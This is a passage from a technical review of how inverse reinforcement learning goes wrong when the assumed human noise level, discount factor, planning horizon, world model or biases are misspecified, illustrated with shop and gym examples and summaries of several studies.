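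A more serious failure occurs when β varies. Let A be worth 4, B worth 3 and C worth 0. In the morning the person is alert, with β = 2, and chooses A over B 88% of the time. In the evening the person is tired, with β = 0.2, and chooses B over C 65% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 1 all day infers that A beats B by 2 and that B beats C by only 0.6. It orders the three outcomes correctly but ranks policies incorrectly. With C set at 0, it values a coin toss between A and C at 1.3 and a certain B at 0.6, so it takes the coin toss. The coin toss is actually worth 2, and B is worth 3.

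The same thing happens if the morning and evening choices come from two people who want the same things. The obvious fix is to give each person a separate β, but that requires some way to determine each β.

β can even vary within a single demonstration. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), each feature of the reward has its own β, which is low if the demonstrator wasn't paying attention to that feature. The likelihood then depends only on the product of each feature's β and its weight in the reward. A feature that the person cares about but overlooked looks just like one that the person doesn't care about, and with one β per feature this error changes the trade-offs, not just the overall scale. The proposed remedy is to ask for more demonstrations with instructions to attend to particular features, and to give these demonstrations their own β values.

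### Overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, used simulations to measure how much misjudging the human's noise level harms reward learning. Their environment is a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colours, with a goal in one corner and a 10% chance that a move goes astray. The reward is a list of four numbers, one per colour, whose squares add up to 1. Because of this restriction, the learner can't compensate for a wrong β by rescaling the reward, so the guarantee for unlimited data doesn't apply.

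The simulated person gave one of three kinds of feedback: demonstrations (paths through the grid), comparisons (choices between two paths), or "e-stops" (decisions about when to halt a moving robot). The learner received five pieces of one kind, computed an exact posterior over 1,000 candidate rewards, and planned with the posterior mean. Ghosal and colleagues measured its regret on a scale where 0 is as good as planning with the true reward and 1 is as bad as moving at random.

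The experiment compared a learner that always assumed β = 1, one that was given the true value, and one that estimated β in a calibration phase. In that phase, the person gave feedback five times on each of four reward functions that the learner already knew. Because the reward was known, β was the only unknown in the likelihood, and the learner picked the value that made the feedback most probable. The estimates were off by only about 0.05 on average.

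When the simulated person was much noisier than β = 1, the default learner did far worse than the calibrated one, which did about as well as the learner given the true β. When the person was less noisy than β = 1, using the default added little or no regret. The same asymmetry appeared with simulated short-sighted people. Lowering the default β to 0.5 narrowed the gap between the default and calibrated learners, and raising it to 5 widened the gap.

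Ghosal and colleagues offer three propositions to explain this.

1. If the person is optimal, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the learner assumes.
2. The learner becomes more confident as the assumed β increases. At β = 0 the posterior is the same as the prior. As β goes to infinity, the posterior rules out every reward under which the observed choice was not the best one.
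3. If the person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially with the assumed β. It is at most exp(−β × the cost of the mistake).

The third proposition applies to the shop table, where the mistake causes a loss of 2.1. The second holds at the two extremes that the proof covers, but confidence does not necessarily rise steadily between them.

The first proposition is too strong, because its proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which also depends on the reward. Suppose the true rewards for home, the near shop and the far shop are (0, 0.6, 0.8), and compare them with (0, 0, 1), ignoring discounting. An optimal person always goes to the far shop. At an assumed β of 1, this choice has a probability of 44% under the true reward and 58% under the other, so the learner assigns a higher likelihood to the wrong reward, and more trips strengthen this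 error. However, with three options, an optimal person's choice has a probability of at least one third under the true reward for any β. A short record of optimal choices therefore can't come close to ruling out the true reward, whereas a single mistake can at high β.

In this example, underestimating β produces the wrong reward but the right behaviour, since the far shop is best under both rewards. Ghosal and colleagues saw the same pattern. Underestimating β did worsen their results when they measured the squared distance between the inferred and true rewards instead of the regret. They attribute this to constant shifts in the reward, which don't affect behaviour. But the shop example shows that the learner can also be wrong about the second-best option, which would matter if the far shop closed.

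They advise erring on the low side when no good estimate of β is available. This is sound advice for a machine that will work in the same environment and only needs to choose the best action. It is less sound for a machine that weighs the inferred reward against a known penalty, because underestimating β makes the machine overestimate how strongly the person wants things.

### A newer test agrees on the direction

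Bajgar and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 with their method based on Q-values. They picked four values of β that ranged from nearly random to optimal behaviour in gridworlds, and tested every pairing of the learner's assumed β with the demonstrator's actual β, using 30 random seeds and 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations. They scored each learner by comparing the probabilities that the learner and the demonstrator gave to the best action.

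Slightly underestimating β again did better than overestimating it. With little data, assuming a noisier demonstrator than the real one even gave the best results, whereas Ghosal and colleagues had found underestimation merely tolerable. This is odd, because no method can beat exact Bayesian inference with the right prior and the right β, on average, at the task it is optimised for. The likely explanations are that the method uses approximations, whose errors may be smaller when the data have less influence, or that the score measures predicted actions rather than the quality of the inferred reward.

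The two experiments also differ in what the learner could adjust. Bajgar and colleagues put a bell-shaped prior on the rewards, which discourages rescaling but doesn't forbid it. With unlimited data, the learner should therefore match the demonstrator's action probabilities at any assumed β. But β accounted for more of the variation in the scores as demonstrations were added, so even 15 demonstrations were too few for the theorem to help. The studies support assuming a low β in small gridworlds with simulated people, but neither gives a rule for how low it should be. Bajgar and colleagues gave the learner the true β in their main experiments, as is common in the field, so those results don't include this source of error.

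### Different kinds of feedback need different values

Some ways of expressing a preference are harder than others. Steering a robot arm along a good path takes skill, but choosing the better of two recorded paths may take only a glance. Using a single β for both would give too much weight to the clumsy demonstrations or too little to the easy comparisons.

A learner that can choose what to ask for uses β twice, once to pick the question and once to interpret the answer. Ghosal and colleagues computed how much the learner would find out about the reward from each kind of feedback. Demonstrations, which amount to a choice among all possible paths, were more informative when people were careful, but comparisons were more informative when people were noisy, even with the same β for both. A noisy demonstrator often ends up on a path that reveals little about the reward, while a well-chosen comparison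 leaves only two options, both of them informative.

Whether the right β matters more for choosing questions or for interpreting answers depends on the error. In one simulation, the true values were 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for e-stops, and the default learner assumed 1 for all of them. The right β mattered most for choosing the question, because it steered the learner towards comparisons. The default value underestimated β for comparisons, but using it to interpret them did little damage. In another simulation, the default was 10 and the true values were 1, 0.5 and 0.1. The right β mattered more for interpreting the answers, because the default learner still asked mainly for demonstrations, which were the best choice, but drew far too strong a conclusion from them.

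Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, extended the comparison to six kinds of simulated feedback in ten environments, including walking robots and highway driving. As they added noise, rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost much of their correlation with the true reward. Rewards learned from descriptions, which attach a score to a cluster of similar situations, lost less. Rewards learned from demonstrations started with a lower correlation and changed less.

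This is compatible with the finding that comparisons suit noisy people, because the studies used different setups. Ghosal and colleagues' learner had the person's correct noise level and picked the most informative comparison, while Metz and colleagues drew their comparisons from a fixed dataset. Metz and colleagues also found that moderate noise sometimes made the trained agent behave better even though it made the learned reward worse, particularly with corrections. They suspect that the noise keeps the learner from fitting too closely to pairs of paths that are almost equally good. An agent's performance is therefore a poor guide to whether the noise model was right.

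*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts β even more finely, varying it from one comparison to the next in preference training for language models.

### Where can the value come from?

Behaviour reveals only the product of β and the reward, so estimating β requires outside information about the reward. Calibration provides this information by assigning the person a known reward to pursue.

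Ghosal and colleagues tried this with seven people aged 21 to 58. Each person saw five reward functions, displayed as points per colour, and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard. The game ran at six steps per second, and the marker kept sliding in its last direction if the player didn't press a key in time. The comparisons had no time limit. For each reward function, the learner estimated β from the other four and then inferred the reward as if it were unknown, which gave 35 trials.

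When people gave demonstrations, calibrating β reduced regret compared with assuming β = 1 (p = 0.02). For comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly, it made no significant difference (p = 0.34). The benefit was clearest when the learner chose whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison (p = 0.0001). These p-values probably overstate the evidence, because the 35 trials come from seven people and trials by the same person are likely to be similar. Still, as in the simulations, the gains were largest where the default overestimated how reliable people were.

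A β measured in such a game applies to the same person's behaviour at home only if we know how the stakes in the game compare with those in the real task, because β measures noise relative to the size of the reward. In the simulated gridworlds the stakes match by construction, since every reward vector has length 1, but nobody knows how many game points a loaf of bread is worth to a shopper. People may also take more or less care over their own groceries than over coloured tiles. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that getting someone to act on a known reward will be difficult in some settings, and suggest averaging over the unknown reward instead, but then the prior over rewards has to set the scale.

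*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a known temperature in its theory, but lists two other ways to set it, which are learning it jointly with the reward or choosing the value that does best on a validation criterion. Joint learning has the same ambiguity unless something else fixes the reward's scale. When the class of rewards is restricted, validation on withheld behaviour can reveal a badly wrong β, such as β = 5 for someone who splits 6–4 between options whose rewards differ by 1. If the learner can freely rescale the reward, however, it can predict the withheld choices equally well with any β, so validation can't identify the right one.

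## What if the discount factor, planning horizon or world model is wrong?

A wrong discount factor changes how much the person seems to want one thing compared with another, whereas a wrong β mostly changes the scale of the reward. The discount factor has this effect because the learner gives later rewards too much or too little weight, and more data does not correct it. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* points out that published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely, so large errors in the discount factor are likely.

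### A wrong discount factor can reverse a preference

The near shop now has a reward of 1 and the far shop a reward of 1.5. Each reward arrives one step after the person enters the shop, so γ multiplies the near shop's reward once and the far shop's three times. The person's discount factor is 0.5, but the learner assumes it is 0.9. Both use the same β.

For the person, the near shop is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the far shop 0.5³ × 1.5 = 0.19, a difference of 0.3125 before rounding. With exact choice probabilities and the right β, the learner recovers this difference perfectly. It then holds the near shop's reward at 1 and looks for the far-shop reward F that produces the same difference at γ = 0.9:

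0.9 × 1 − 0.9³ × F = 0.3125, so F = 0.5875 / 0.729 = 0.81.

The person likes the far shop more but is too impatient to walk there. The learner models the person as patient, so it infers that they like the near shop more. Both explanations predict the same trips from home, so the mistake only matters once the delays change. If both shops start delivering in one step, a shopping assistant that uses the inferred reward will order from the near shop, and the person will get a reward of 1 instead of 1.5.

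| Discount factor the learner assumes | 0.5 (the truth) | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred reward of the far shop | 1.50 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

The inferred preference reverses once the assumed γ passes about 0.77. Assuming too low a γ inflates the far shop's inferred reward. If the person's true γ is 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.5, it infers a reward of 5.5, because someone that impatient would walk that far only for a shop they liked very much.

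A wrong planning horizon can do more damage. The far shop's reward comes on the third move, so a person who looks only two moves ahead doesn't see it. With the original rewards of 6 and 10, γ = 0.9 and β = 1, that person goes to the near shop on 99.8% of trips, and a learner that assumes unlimited foresight infers that the far shop is worth 0. If instead the person sees the whole road and the learner assumes a two-move horizon, the far shop's reward doesn't affect the learner's predictions, so the learner can't learn anything about that reward from any number of trips.

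Holding the near shop's reward at 1 is a simple normalisation, a rule for choosing among equivalent rewards. For the maximum entropy model, *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that each policy corresponds to exactly one normalised reward. The formula for that reward contains the assumed discount factor and dynamics, so if these are wrong, the learner gets a unique but wrong reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) warns more generally that under a wrong behavioural model, the normalised reward is still well defined but may not be the agent's own.

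### Why even a tiny error removes the guarantee

In the table, small errors in γ do little harm because the example allows only the shops to carry a reward. Assuming 0.51 instead of 0.5, for instance, only changes the far shop's recovered reward from 1.50 to 1.49.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* proves that, if any move can carry a reward, an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor γ can leave a STARC distance of 0.5 or just under it between the inferred and true rewards. This holds for all three standard behavioural models, in any environment where actions affect where the person ends up. The distance between a real preference and complete indifference is also 0.5.

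The cause is potential shaping. Suppose the person discounts at γ₁. Adding γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to their reward does not change their behaviour. To see what the same addition does at another discount factor γ₂, split it in two:

γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [ γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s) ] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′).

The part in brackets is ordinary shaping at γ₂, so it doesn't change the optimal policy there. The remainder is a real reward for arriving at s′. We can choose Φ large enough for the remainder to outweigh everything else the person wants, however close γ₁ and γ₂ are.

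Suppose γ₁ = 0.90, γ₂ = 0.91, the shops have their original rewards of 6 and 10, and the fork in the road has a potential of 1,000. Shaping with γ₁ adds a reward of 900 for reaching the fork and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At a discount factor of 0.90, the penalty is discounted to 900 and the two cancel. At 0.91, it is discounted to 910, which leaves a net −10 and lowers the far shop's value from 8.3 to −1.7, below the near shop's 6.

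If two people both discount at 0.90, one with the ordinary reward and one with the shaped reward, they make the same trips, so a learner that assumes 0.91 infers the same reward for both. But at 0.91 their rewards rank the two shops in opposite orders, so the learner must be wrong about at least one of them. If we judge the result at 0.90 instead, the two people's rewards agree, but the learner could infer any of many rewards that differ by shaping at 0.91. These fit the trips equally well at 0.91 and disagree with each other at 0.90. The theorem therefore holds whichever discount factor we use to measure the distance.

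The figure of 0.5 comes from considering two people, one whose reward consists only of shaping and one whose reward is the exact negative of that. At γ₁ both are indifferent, so under the Boltzmann model both act at random, and the learner infers the same reward for each. At γ₂ their rewards rank all policies in opposite orders and are a distance of 1 apart, so the inferred reward must be at least 0.5 from one of them. It is exactly 0.5 from both if the learner infers that they have no preferences. If it infers any preference, its STARC distance from one of them is at least 0.71, which is no better than chance.

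The paper suggests restricting the reward class to exclude such pairs of rewards, and we can work out how much a simple restriction helps. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and some maximum R_max. Values then lie between 0 and R_max / (1 − γ₁), and if two such rewards differ by shaping, the potential can be no larger than that. The remainder is therefore at most

|γ₁ − γ₂| · R_max / (1 − γ₁).

At γ₁ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 in γ leaves an ambiguity of at most a tenth of R_max in the reward. At γ₁ = 0.99, the same error can leave an ambiguity as large as R_max. Tasks with long horizons therefore need a far more accurate γ. Even an ambiguity of a tenth of R_max can outweigh the preferences of someone who cares only mildly about the outcome. Hong and colleagues (2022) proved bounds that grow in proportion to the error in the model, but they assumed that a single reward fits the data best, which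 rules out this ambiguity.

### A wrong map of the world

A similar theorem covers transition dynamics. If the learner's model of the dynamics differs from the dynamics the person faced, even for one action in one state, the STARC distance can again be 0.5 or just under it. The cause this time is S′-redistribution, which leaves average rewards unchanged only under the true probabilities, as in the example of the bread at the near shop.

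The paper illustrates this with a slippery grid. When the person tries to move right, they land to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. Consider two rewards:

- Reward A pays 1 for any landing on the right, −1 for any landing on the left and 0 for straight up or down.
- Reward B pays −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for the two diagonal landings on that side. On the left it pays 1 and −2, and straight up or down again pays 0.

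On the slippery floor, both rewards average 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left and 0 for up or down. On a dry floor, where every move succeeds, reward A favours going right and reward B favours going left. A learner that watches someone on the slippery floor and plans for a dry one cannot tell which reward is right.

Restricting the reward class helps here too. If rewards may depend only on the state and the action, there is nothing left to redistribute between outcomes. Shaping still causes trouble, because the average potential of the next state depends on the dynamics. Writing E₁ and E₂ for averages under the true and the assumed dynamics, the leftover reward is

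γ · ( E₁[Φ(s′)] − E₂[Φ(s′)] ).

If the learner infers a single reward for each shop, even this disappears, and the error in the inferred reward is proportionate to the error in the world model. Suppose the far shop is closed one day in five. The person knows this but can't tell which days, while the learner thinks the shop is always open. The person values the trip at 0.8 × 8.1 = 6.48, so the learner infers a reward of 8 instead of 10. Overestimating the chance that the shop is open by a quarter makes the learner underestimate the reward by a fifth.

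Observing the demonstrator in several environments helps less when the learner has the dynamics wrong. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that such observations can make a reward transfer even when they don't fully identify it, but the learner has to know the dynamics of each environment.

Errors in a map can end up in the learned reward. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a system that learned rewards for road segments from the routes people took. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private property because it has a gate, but the gate never closes and drivers used the road. The system could adjust each segment's reward separately, so it gave the gated segment a large positive reward, which cancelled the penalty for private roads. This improved its route recommendations, but the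 large reward compensates for the map error and doesn't show that drivers value the gated segment itself.

### People who do not discount exponentially

So far the person and the learner have used different values of γ. Many behavioural studies suggest that people don't have a constant γ and that hyperbolic discounting describes them better. It gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1 / (1 + kt). With k = 1, waiting one step instead of none halves the reward's weight, but waiting eleven steps instead of ten reduces it by only 8%.

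Skalse and Abate (2025) give the example of a gym in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. Joining costs 1, exercising costs 16, and the benefits, worth 30, arrive one step after the exercise. Going home is worth 0 at any point. When a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 is deciding whether to join, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining looks worthwhile. Once they have joined, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

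What does it mean to act well with preferences like these? Skalse and Abate define three types of person:

- A resolute person sticks to the original plan, so they join and exercise.
- A naive person joins because they expect to exercise, and then goes home.
- A sophisticated person foresees this and never joins.

They then build a Boltzmann version of each.

At β = 1, the naive person joins 73% of the time and then exercises 27% of the time. A standard learner that assumes exponential discounting at γ = 0.9 can fit both numbers exactly by inferring that joining is worth +1 and that exercise, with its benefits, is worth −1. It infers that the person values gym membership itself, when in fact they joined planning to exercise and usually didn't follow through. Skalse and Abate leave the general study of learners with the wrong discount function to future work.

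Their theorems show that a learner can fail even when it has the right discount function, knows which type of person it is watching and has unlimited data. Suppose another naive person gets +1 from joining, −2 from exercising and 2 from the benefits. For them the decision to join is also worth 1, and the decision to exercise is worth −2 + 2/2 = −1, so they behave exactly like the first person. If a machine plans for both using exponential discounting at γ = 0.9, exercising after joining is worth −16 + 27 = 11 for the first person and −2 + 1.8 = −0.2 for the second. The machine should send the first to exercise and the second home, but it can't tell which is which because they behave identically.

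Skalse and Abate proved that this happens in almost any environment where every episode ends within a fixed number of steps. For every reward, another reward produces the same behaviour but has a different optimal policy under exponential discounting. The only possible exception is when γ matches the person's discount for the first step of delay, here 0.5. Even then, the optimal policies can differ, as they do in the gym example, where an exponential planner would have the first person go straight home and the second join. The theorems cover any non-exponential discount function, including one that gives full weight to the next n steps and none to later ones.

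The machine could avoid this problem by planning with the person's own discount function. But then its designers have to decide whether it should serve the person who wanted to join or the same person a step later, who wants to go home, and they can't settle that from the person's behaviour.

### When a horizon that is too short gives better behaviour

Deliberately assuming too low a discount factor can still help. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that with limited data, learners often reproduced an expert's behaviour better with a discount factor below the expert's own. They attribute this to overfitting. When the discount factor is high, many policies can fit the few observed choices, and most of these go wrong in states where the expert was never observed. Lowering the discount factor, they argue, reduces the number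 of policies the learner can choose from.

Their theorem bounds how much value the learner's policy loses, measured with the true reward and the true discount factor γ₀. With γ̂ for the learner's discount factor, N for the number of observed state-action pairs, |S| for the number of states, |Π| for the number of policies that can be optimal at γ̂, and δ for the probability that the bound fails, the loss is at most

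2R_max / (1 − γ̂)² · √( log( |S||Π| / 2δ ) / 2N ) + (γ₀ − γ̂) · R_max / ( (1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂) ).

The square-root term comes from estimating the reward from limited data. It grows with γ̂, because a longer horizon lets errors in the reward add up over more steps and because |Π| grows. The other term comes from planning with the wrong horizon and falls to zero as γ̂ approaches γ₀. The best γ̂ balances the two terms. More data shrinks only the first, so the best γ̂ should move towards γ₀ as N increases.

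This explanation is reasonable, but the theorem gives it little support. In a grid of 100 states with 100 observed pairs, γ₀ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, no policy can lose more than 100 × R_max. The theorem's bound is at least 99 × R_max for every choice of γ̂, even when |Π| is 1, its smallest possible value.

The proof also has gaps. The estimation error grows with √N in the appendix's derivation but shrinks with 1/√N in the theorem. The proof concerns the reward closest to the true one among those that fit the data, but the algorithm may return a different one. Finally, the claim that only one policy can be optimal at γ̂ = 0 holds only if the action with the highest immediate reward in each state is fixed in advance. If the learner is free to choose that action, it can make any deterministic policy optimal.

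The experiments are better evidence. Xu and colleagues used four kinds of task, with ten random environments for each and a true discount factor of 0.99:

- a 10-by-10 grid with 4 rewarded goals
- a 15-by-15 grid with 6 rewarded goals
- a grid of objects whose rewards depend linearly on the features of nearby objects
- a similar grid in which the dependence is nonlinear

They adapted two older algorithms, Ng and Russell's linear programming method and maximum entropy IRL. To choose γ̂, they put 80% of the expert's state-action pairs in a training set and 20% in a validation set, and tried 20 discount factors between 0 and 0.99. For each one, they learned a reward from the training set, computed the best policy for that reward and discount factor, and counted the validation states in which this policy chose a different action from the expert. They selected the discount factor with the fewest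 errors.

In all four tasks, with both algorithms and every amount of data tested, the best discount factor was below 0.99. Cross-validation picked values that did almost as well as the best ones, which the researchers found by training on all the data and comparing the results with the expert's action in every state.

As the amount of data grew, the best discount factor started high, dropped sharply and then rose again, rather than rising steadily as the simple account predicts. Xu and colleagues explain the high start by saying that a learner with almost no data needs foresight to generalise to neighbouring states, and that this matters more than overfitting. With plentiful data, the linear programming method made few errors even at very low discount factors, because it could copy the expert's action in each state. This also counts against the idea that a low γ̂ leaves the learner with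 few policies.

These results are consistent with the theorems about wrong discount factors, because Xu and colleagues scored the policy, not the reward. The learner planned with the same γ̂ it had used for learning, so errors in the reward and in the discount factor could offset each other. Similarly, in the shop example, the learner that assumed 0.9 predicted every trip correctly but got the preference backwards. A discount factor chosen by cross-validation also doesn't measure the person's patience. In these experiments the expert's true value was always 0.99 and the chosen value was always lower, so a designer who took the chosen value to be the expert's own would think the expert more impatient than they were.

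A low discount factor can also make IRL give too little weight to the expert's later behaviour. Many IRL algorithms compare how often the learner and the expert visit each state, and they discount later visits. At γ = 0.9, all steps after the 44th together make up less than 1% of the total weight. Jarboui and Perchet (2021), in *A Generalised Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework*, argued that this favours policies that match the expert's early behaviour over those that match it in the long run. They gave later states more weight and reported better performance on several simulated control tasks. Tests on small grids, where every state counts equally in the score, would not reveal this problem.

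### A ten-step horizon on real roads

The Google Maps study tested planning horizons on human behaviour, using 110 million trips for training and 10 million for evaluation. Its road network has about 200 million states. The model doesn't discount future rewards, because every trip ends at a known destination.

The team's method, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, splits the traveller's planning at a horizon H. For the first H steps, the traveller chooses noisily and considers all continuations, as in the maximum entropy model. After that, they follow the single best route to the destination. Unlike the short-sighted shopper, who sees nothing past the horizon, the traveller knows roughly what lies beyond it, so distant rewards still affect their first turn.

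Different values of H reproduce older methods. H = 0 gives maximum margin planning, in which the traveller never makes a mistake. H = 1 gives the Boltzmann model, and an unlimited H gives the maximum entropy model. The table shows how often the recommended route exactly matched the traveller's actual route in nine test cities, with the most flexible reward function in each case.

| Model of the traveller | Driving | Two-wheelers |
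|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning | 46.8% | 52.2% |
| Boltzmann | 49.9% | 55.5% |
| Maximum entropy | 50.1% | 54.9% |
| Receding horizon | 50.3% | 55.6% |

When the team varied the horizon, H = 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than the maximum entropy model. They suggest this horizon fits people better because people may weigh all the nearby options and approximate the rest of the journey.

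The data only weakly support this explanation. The receding-horizon model beats the next-best model by 0.2 percentage points for driving and by about the same for two-wheelers, and the team counted differences as significant at p < 0.122, which is looser than the usual 0.05. The choice of reward function mattered far more. With a simple linear reward, the same receding-horizon model matched only 45.5% of driving routes. As in the experiments of Xu and colleagues, the score measures how well the model predicts behaviour. The team acknowledge that their system will have learned some rewards that don't reflect what travellers want.

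The method also assumes that every traveller has the same planning horizon on every trip. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) cites evidence that planning depth varies even while one person works on a single task, and infers that depth from behaviour instead of fixing it in advance.

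## What if the human errs systematically?

Short-sighted planning and many other human habits are biases, meaning that they push a person's choices in a consistent direction. Random mistakes average out over many choices, but a learning algorithm that doesn't account for a bias treats it as a preference.

Suppose the shopper has β = 1, the near shop is worth 6 and the far shop is worth 10. The shopper goes to the near shop by random mistake on 11% of trips, and a learner that observes enough trips still recovers the far shop's value of 10. Now suppose the smell of fresh bread draws the shopper into the near shop, as if it added 3 to that shop's value at the moment of choice, and the shopper regrets going there every time. The shopper now reaches the far shop on only 29% of trips. A learner that ignores the smell infers that the far shop is worth 6.3, and observing more trips increases its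 confidence in this wrong value.

### Temptation, procrastination and forgetting

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that allows for systematic errors. In their simulated neighbourhood, Alice sets off for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a donut store and goes in. She is a naive hyperbolic discounter, meaning that she gives extra weight to immediate rewards and doesn't foresee that she will. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the store.

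The learner infers the person's rewards, beliefs, discounting and noise together. In one test, it was given three outings by the same person, two ending at a donut store and one reaching the cafe by the long route. It assigned a 59% probability to the person preferring the cafe. The detour matters most because it wastes effort unless the person is avoiding something. A learner that doesn't model time inconsistency infers that the person prefers donuts and has to treat the detour as noise.

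Evans and colleagues showed the same outings to 50 people, and 54% of them judged that the walker preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 points. That is not a consensus, and even a consensus would show only that the learner reasons as people do, because the walker was imaginary and had no true preference to check against. The researchers list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for later work.

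Steinhardt and Evans, in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), give the example of a procrastinator who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing the work has a reward of −1 on any day, and the reward for finishing shrinks slightly each day, so an optimal person would do it on the first day or never. This person does it on the last day. After six days, a learner that assumes optimality plus an unknown amount of noise assigns a very high probability to the reward for finishing being too small to justify the work. Once the person finishes, the learner attributes the whole record to heavy noise, and its estimate of the reward returns to roughly where it began. A learner that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to the person not caring about finishing.

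Other errors come from gaps in what the person knows or remembers. If someone walks to a cafe that has already closed, a learner that assumes full knowledge may infer that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords, it may infer that they like resetting passwords. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models this kind of error directly, by giving the simulated person an imperfect memory and inferring the memory's properties from the person's actions.

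A learner can predict a person's actions accurately and still infer the wrong reward. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers that the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of their actions correctly, while one that identifies the goal but makes small errors about how the tasks lead to it could easily predict fewer.

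### Writing each bias as a change to one equation

How much damage do biases do, and does it depend on the bias? Real people can't easily settle this, because nobody knows their true rewards. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used simulated people instead. They started from the Bellman update, the calculation that produces optimal values when a planner repeats it:

V(s) ← max over a of E[ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ].

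Each bias changes one part of this update and has a setting for its strength.

| Bias | Change to the update | Effect of the setting |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | An average weighted by exp(β × value) replaces the maximum | Lower β means noisier choices |
| Illusion of control | Each outcome's probability P becomes proportional to Pⁿ | Above n = 1, likely outcomes seem surer than they are; near 0, all possible outcomes seem equally likely |
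| Optimism or pessimism | P becomes proportional to P · exp(ω(r + γV)) | Positive ω favours good outcomes, negative ω bad ones |
| Prospect bias | Gains become log(1 + r), losses −c · log(1 + \|r\|) | Large c means that avoiding losses dominates |
| Extremal | The larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV replaces r + γV | Near α = 1, only the best single moment counts |
| Myopic discounting | A smaller γ | Near 0, only the next reward counts |
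| Myopic planning | Stop after h updates | At h = 1, only the next reward counts |
| Hyperbolic discounting | (r + V) / (1 + kV) replaces r + γV | Larger k means a stronger pull towards the present |

Suppose again that the far shop is closed one day in five. A shopper with an illusion of control of n = 2 treats it as open with probability 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 94%, so they value the trip at 0.94 × 8.1 = 7.6 instead of 6.5. A learner that assumes the shopper uses the true 80% infers a reward of 11.8 for the far shop instead of 10.

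Chan and colleagues ran their simulations in three kinds of environment:

- Twenty random MDPs, each with 10 states and 2 actions. Leaving any of three states earned a reward with four possible values, which gives 64 candidate reward functions. The learner saw 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour.
- A slippery 5-by-5 grid with holes that cost 10 and two goals worth between 0 and 4 each.
- A driving task in which a car has to merge between two slower cars.

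In the first two, the learner computed the exact posterior, so any error came from the behaviour or the human model, not from approximate inference. The score was the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the learner gives to the true reward, so lower is better. With 64 equally likely rewards, it starts at log 64 ≈ 4.2.

### Treating a bias as noise can be worse than learning nothing

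In one set of runs, the learner assumed Boltzmann noise with β = 10 regardless of the person's actual bias. Its log loss was far higher than that of a learner with the right model, and in some cases higher than with no data at all. The choice of human model mattered much more than which bias the person had. The driving task gave the same result.

In the shop example, evidence can make both a learner's beliefs and its decisions worse. Suppose the learner initially considers 6, 8, 10 and 12 equally likely as the far shop's reward, and the true reward is 10. A shopper who looks only two moves ahead will probably make all ten trips to the near shop. After seeing those trips, a learner that assumes the shopper has β = 1 and full foresight gives 6 a probability of 99.9% and the true reward about four chances in a billion. Its log loss rises from 1.4 to 19. Before the trips, a shopping assistant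 acting on the average reward of 9 would have correctly gone to the far shop. Afterwards, it goes to the near one.

The human model doesn't have to be perfect, however. In many of the simulations, a learner with the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. Even a learner with the wrong type of myopia beat the Boltzmann learner, for example when the person planned only a few steps ahead and the learner modelled this as a low discount factor, or the other way round. This is encouraging for methods that learn the human model from data, such as *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025).

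### A bias can reveal more than rational behaviour

Chan and colleagues also compared biased people with perfectly rational ones when the learner had the correct model of each. In the random MDPs, every bias except prospect bias had at least one strength at which the learner inferred the reward better than from rational behaviour, contrary to what they had expected. With 30 steps of data, optimism at ω = 3.16 helped most, followed by an illusion of control at n = 0.1 and Boltzmann noise at β = 10. The grid gave similar results. These comparisons use the most helpful strength of each bias. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference harder.

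The driving task shows how a bias can make the reward easier to infer. The driver wants to move into the right lane, where two cars are travelling at a speed of 0.8, but would like to keep to 1.2. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars however much they care about speed. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead also merges if they care little about speed, but tries to overtake by going off the road if they care a lot. The short-sighted driver drives worse, but an observer can tell from their behaviour whether they care a lot about speed.

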